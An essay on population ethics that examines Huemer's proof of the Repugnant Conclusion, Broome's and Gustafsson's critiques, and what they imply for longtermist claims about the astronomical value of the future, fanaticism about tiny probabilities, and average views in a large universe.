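| World | People and welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | the same 1 million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | the same 100 million as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million |

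1. A+ is better than A. Everyone in A gains a unit of welfare, and the newcomers have lives worth living. Huemer's Benign Addition Principle holds that any such change is an improvement.
2. Z is better than A+. The two worlds contain the same people, but Z has more total welfare, a higher average and perfect equality. Huemer calls the principle behind this step Non-anti-egalitarianism.
3. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. This is transitivity.

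Huemer supports the first step with the principle that one world is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would prefer it out of self-interest. The original million would prefer A+ because they gain from it, and the newcomers would rather live at welfare level 1 than not exist. Some philosophers don't count the interests of people who exist in only one of the outcomes. Huemer replies that A+ is still better in that case, because the original million gain.

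He argues that the second step could fail only if equality made things worse, which almost nobody believes. He also gives two arguments for transitivity. The first is that someone who preferred P to Q, Q to R and R to P would pay a little for each trade and end up with the original item and less money. The second is that if four unrelated goods formed a circle, with P better than Q, Q better than R, R better than S and S better than P, then P and R together would be both better and worse than Q and S together, depending on how one paired them.

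In his 2025 paper, Broome criticizes Parfit's continuum argument, which reaches Z through ever larger populations with ever lower welfare, rather than proofs of this kind. He argues that welfare might level off on the way. Suppose it falls from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, then to 56.25, halving its distance from 50 each time. It keeps falling for ever but never reaches 50. On a ranking that works this way, 20 billion people might need a welfare above 75 to be better than ten billion at 100, and 100 billion people might need more than 55, while no number of people at 50 would be enough.

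Parfit's mistake is in the order of two phrases. "For every population, there is some drop that extra people can make up for" allows the drops to shrink towards nothing. "There is one drop that extra people can make up for in every population" rules this out and leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Broome doubts that we can tell the two claims apart by intuition. He also shows that none of this requires the ranking of populations to be vague or incomplete.

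Huemer's proof has only two comparisons, so it can't fail in this way. The mere addition argument, with its fixed 8 per cent drop in each round, can't either. Anyone who denies the Repugnant Conclusion on Broome's grounds still has to reject one of Huemer's three principles.

Those principles can rest on better intuitions than the one against Z by Broome's standard, because one can run the proof with one person in A and a hundred in Z. By Gustafsson's standard, the first step is safe, since nobody loses anything. The second looks worse, because a million people fall from 101 to 3 so that 99 million can rise from 1 to 3. But a totalist could divide it into milder steps. First, the million at 101 share equally with a million at 1, so that all two million have 51. They then share with two million more, which leaves four million at 26. After seven such rounds everyone is at 2, and a final gain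 of one unit each produces Z. If each round also adds a little welfare, Huemer's second principle implies that it is an improvement, and no round imposes a huge loss on a few for a tiny gain to a great many. A critic could still say that some goods found only in the best lives disappear along the way, but would need to defend that claim without relying on the intuition about Z.

The first step is more open to dispute. Caviola and colleagues asked participants to compare a world of 1,000 people at +100 with one that also had 1,000 people at +10. Participants' gut reactions favoured leaving the extra people out (2.71), and reflection weakened this preference without removing it (3.39). This comparison involved mere addition, without Huemer's extra unit for the original people, so it doesn't directly test his principle. When asked in the abstract, participants said that adding such happy people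 was good. In another of these studies, 369 participants judged it good to add a very happy person, both to an empty world and to one with ten billion people, whereas Broome believes that most non-philosophers regard adding people as neutral.

So people accept the general idea behind the first step more readily than its application. Huemer can say that their judgements about concrete cases show the same fixation on averages that led participants to add sufferers to a miserable world. The first step also fails on some theories for other reasons. On the threshold view in Broome's *Weighing lives*, the harm of adding 99 million people at welfare 1 can easily outweigh a gain of one unit each for a million. On Gustafsson's critical-range view, with a range from 0 to 10, A+ is neither better nor worse than A. The proof then fails at its first step, even for someone who gives no weight to the intuition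 against Z.

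## What the argument means for claims about the astronomical value of the future

According to the textbook chapter *Population Ethics*, the total view has its greatest practical effect on how much weight we give to humanity's long-term future. If a vast number of people could live good lives after us, an act that makes this even slightly more likely might do more good than anything we could do for people alive today. Many of these astronomical-value arguments draw on the total view, so their strength depends partly on whether the intuition against Z is good evidence.

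### The multiplication

In its simplest form, the argument multiplies three quantities:

expected gain = N × w × Δp

N is the number of future lives at stake, w is their average welfare, and Δp is the change an act makes in the probability that these lives come about. The total view justifies multiplying N by w, but multiplying the result by Δp also requires assuming that the value of a risky act is its expected value, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

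Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) argued that under total utilitarianism we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill argue on broader grounds that in today's most important decisions, such as how to spend charitable money, the best options are close to the best for the far future and do most of their good there. They define the far future as everything from about a century ahead.

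Their most cautious figure for N is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. They reach it by assuming that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species lasts, with ten billion lives per century. They think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, because even a slight chance of a much bigger future raises the expected number enormously. A 0.01 per cent chance that humanity fills the Milky Way would alone add 10³² lives to the expected number.

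One of their examples concerns pandemics. They put the risk of a pandemic wiping out humanity in the next 100 years at about 1 in 22,000, and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce that risk by 1%. The spending would then lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 2.2 million, or about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ for each $100.

| Expected future lives | Expected lives gained per $100 |
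|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | About 200 million |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | About 200 |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | About 0.02 |

For comparison, $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives, so pandemic prevention does far better on the first two estimates and slightly worse on the third. The figures in the table are numbers of lives and don't include w, but Greaves and MacAskill assume that future lives will on average be well above neutral.

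### What debunking adds

No one seems to have applied Gustafsson's chapter to arguments like this one. *Population Ethics* comes closest. It cites the chapter in defence of the total view and discusses the long-term future elsewhere, but it doesn't connect the two. The connection is therefore an inference, and it is limited because debunking our intuitions about the Repugnant Conclusion removes an objection to the total view without giving a reason to accept it.

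Suppose someone at first thinks the total view is as likely to be true as false. They then notice that Z seems worse than A, and judge this reaction ten times as likely if the total view is false as if it is true, so their confidence in the view should drop to one in eleven. If Gustafsson convinces them that people would have had the same reaction either way, their confidence should return to one half, but they would have no reason to raise it further.

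For some people even that change would make little practical difference. *Population Ethics* reports an argument by Greaves and Toby Ord about people who are unsure which moral theory is right. On one plausible way of handling this uncertainty, the more future lives are at stake, the more strongly one should favour what the total view recommends, even with little confidence in it. If we weight each theory's stakes by its probability, raising the total view's probability from one in eleven to a half makes it count 5.5 times as much, while going from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁴ future lives raises the stakes a million times. Someone who reasons this way would already have prioritised the future without the debunking argument. But they are letting a small probability and an enormous value decide the matter, which many people distrust.

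### Many good lives, or many mediocre ones

Someone who is certain that A is better than Z, and so rejects the Repugnant Conclusion, can still want to prevent extinction. In one possible history, ten billion people live at welfare 60 and humanity then dies out. In another, the same ten billion live equally well and 10¹⁴ others follow them, also at 60. The second history has far more people and nobody is worse off, so preferring it doesn't require accepting lower welfare in exchange for more people.

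Theories designed to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion can also assign astronomical value to the future. With a critical level of 10, a future life at welfare level 60 adds 50 units of value, compared with 60 on the total view. With a critical range from 0 to 10, the longer history is better at every level in the range. *Population Ethics* points out that only an implausibly high critical level, one at which even today's average life counts as negative, might remove the priority of preventing catastrophes that would cut history short.

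Person-affecting views do resist the argument, because they hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who are never born can't be worse off. This objection doesn't rely on our intuition about Z, so debunking that intuition doesn't answer it. Greaves and MacAskill answer it with a different example, the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in almost every domain. They suggest that such a system, or a dictator who controlled it, could shape a populous civilisation for as long as that civilisation lasted. Work to make the civilisation better would benefit a population that will be huge in any case, and most theories count this as an improvement.

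The Repugnant Conclusion becomes relevant when one possible future has more people and another has better lives. In one of the scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill consider, conscious digital beings raise the number of future lives on Earth from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸. Suppose the smaller population would have lives at welfare level 100 and the larger one lives at 0.1. The totals are 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷, so the total view favours the larger population by a factor of ten. This is the choice between A and Z with different numbers. Anyone who trusts the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion has a reason to choose the smaller population, but those who accept Gustafsson's argument should give that reason little weight and would need some other ground for choosing either future.

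### When the numbers feel decisive

Some people have the opposite intuition, that a trillion trillion lives must outweigh anything we could do for the people alive now. If intuitions about extreme trade-offs are unreliable, this one is too. The pandemic example shows that such a feeling can miss differences that change the answer. Both 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁸ feel like unimaginably many lives, but bednets are slightly better than pandemic prevention if the figure is 10¹⁴, while pandemic prevention is about 8,000 times as good as bednets if it is 10¹⁸.

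Greaves and MacAskill rely on multiplying value by the number of lives rather than on intuition, but that step also needs a justification. Variable value theories reject it, holding that each extra life adds less value than the one before and that the total contribution of numbers approaches a ceiling. A totalist may find it absurd that, as a result, a large enough benefit to ten billion people could outweigh any number of additional good lives. But that reaction concerns an extreme trade-off, so a totalist who has used Gustafsson's argument against the intuition about Z can't appeal to it.

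The totalist might answer that people tend to underrate quantity, so if the numbers feel decisive anyway, they must matter even more than we think. But people underrate quantity in this case only if value rises in proportion to the number of lives, which is the point in dispute. A better defence would start from general principles that we can test on small populations.

### Tiny probabilities

Many of the same arguments also involve a tiny probability of enormous value. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the certain option. But anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die.

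Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) defends the gamble in its most general form. He defines fanaticism as the view that for any finite value v and any probability above zero, however small, some finite value V is large enough that a chance of V at that probability, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. His opening case is a choice between giving $2,000 to one of two charities. One would use it to prevent one death from malaria for certain. The other would study whether positronium, an exotic form of matter, could run conscious minds in the distant future, with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible.

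Most people find fanaticism absurd, and Wilkinson responds with his own debunking argument. He cites a study in which jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. In another study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Greaves and MacAskill also suspect that our intuitions about very low probabilities are unreliable.

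The trade-off diagnosis also applies to these cases, because a small error about a tiny probability distorts an expected value just as a small error about the value of a life in Z distorts Z's total. Nobody can intuitively distinguish a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving the quintillion from a chance of one in a thousand trillion, at which the gamble would only match the thousand certain lives.

The psychological evidence supports a narrower claim, however. Treating a 1 per cent risk as no risk would make people undervalue long shots, but Wilkinson notes that people also greatly overestimate some probabilities, which would have the opposite effect. Someone can also accept the total view but reject fanaticism, because the total view ranks outcomes, not gambles. Some philosophers propose ignoring probabilities below a threshold, and many economists cap how much any outcome can count.

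A sequence of gambles from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2020), which Greaves and MacAskill summarise, shows the drawback of such proposals. For example, we might start by saving a thousand lives for certain. Each new gamble offers ten times as many lives at 99 per cent of the previous probability. Every trade looks worth making, but after about 2,750 trades the chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion, and the last gamble looks much worse than the certainty we started with.

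Anyone who wants to avoid fanaticism must then either refuse some trade along the way or deny that "better than" is transitive. Beckstead and Thomas call the first option timidity, the view that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a slight drop in its probability. Someone who distrusts intuition only about extreme trade-offs can still trust it about each 1 per cent drop, just as they can about each small step from A to Z, so they will tend towards fanaticism.

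Wilkinson raises other problems for people who reject fanaticism. They must either let tiny differences in probability reverse their judgements absurdly or give up scale independence, which the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper explains as making the same choice when all the good and bad effects double. Their judgements will also depend on remote events that they can't affect. For example, if extra lives add less and less value as the total approaches a ceiling, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, because their lives help determine how close the total already is to the ceiling. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends this last argument against objections by Russell and Goodsell.

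The practical importance of fanaticism depends on who is acting. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion spent carefully on the risks from superintelligence would reduce the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. That is ten times the one-in-a-million risk of dying while cycling 35 miles, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. If the effect is proportional to the amount spent, a $10,000 donation would reduce the probability by only one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the worry about fanaticism may have force for individuals, and they count it among the weakest points in their case.

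### Average views in a large universe

Even someone who keeps the intuition and rejects the total view may still have to accept that the future has astronomical value. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2022) examines theories on which a world's value is not a sum of separate contributions from each life. The simplest is average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their average welfare. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create new people at 1.5. Creating new people is better on the total view if we create enough of them, but no number is enough on the average view.

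This changes if the world also contains a large background population, meaning people or animals that our choice doesn't affect. Suppose there are Z of them with an average welfare of c, and we add n people at welfare w. The average then rises by

n × (w − c) ÷ (Z + n)

If Z is much larger than n, the denominator hardly changes as n grows, so adding twice as many people does almost twice as much good. The average view then behaves like a critical-level theory with critical level c. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for variable value theories and many egalitarian ones, though at least one egalitarian theory behaves very differently.

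In an example that illustrates the effect, the ten billion people now alive could have an average welfare of 1.5 or 1. If they keep 1.5, there is an even chance that a catastrophe will prevent 10¹⁷ future lives at welfare 2. Accepting 1 is a sacrifice that lowers this probability. The background average is 0. The table shows how much the sacrifice must lower the probability to be justified on the average view.

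| Background population | Reduction needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 4 |
| 10¹³ | About 1 in 8,000 |
| 10²⁰ | About 1 in 40 million |

The middle figure is a cautious estimate of all past mammals since the dinosaurs died out, with each animal counting for less than a human because it has a shorter life and fewer brain cells. The last figure rests on the speculative assumption that there are a thousand other civilisations as large as ours might become. With that figure, the average view almost exactly matches the critical-level theory.

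A defender of the average view could avoid this by counting only beings in the part of the universe that we can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. The restriction can also lead two people with the same theory and the same information to make choices that produce a result they both consider worse.

A large background population makes the future's value large, but not necessarily positive. If distant civilisations are happier than our descendants would be, our survival lowers the average, and on the average view it could be astronomically bad. If the background average is zero or lower, these theories also imply what Tarsney and Thomas call Repugnant Addition, which says that for any group with excellent lives, it would be better to add some larger group with lives barely worth living instead. The intuition against Z then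 counts against the average view as well as the total view, and if Gustafsson is right to discount that intuition, the objection to both views is weaker.
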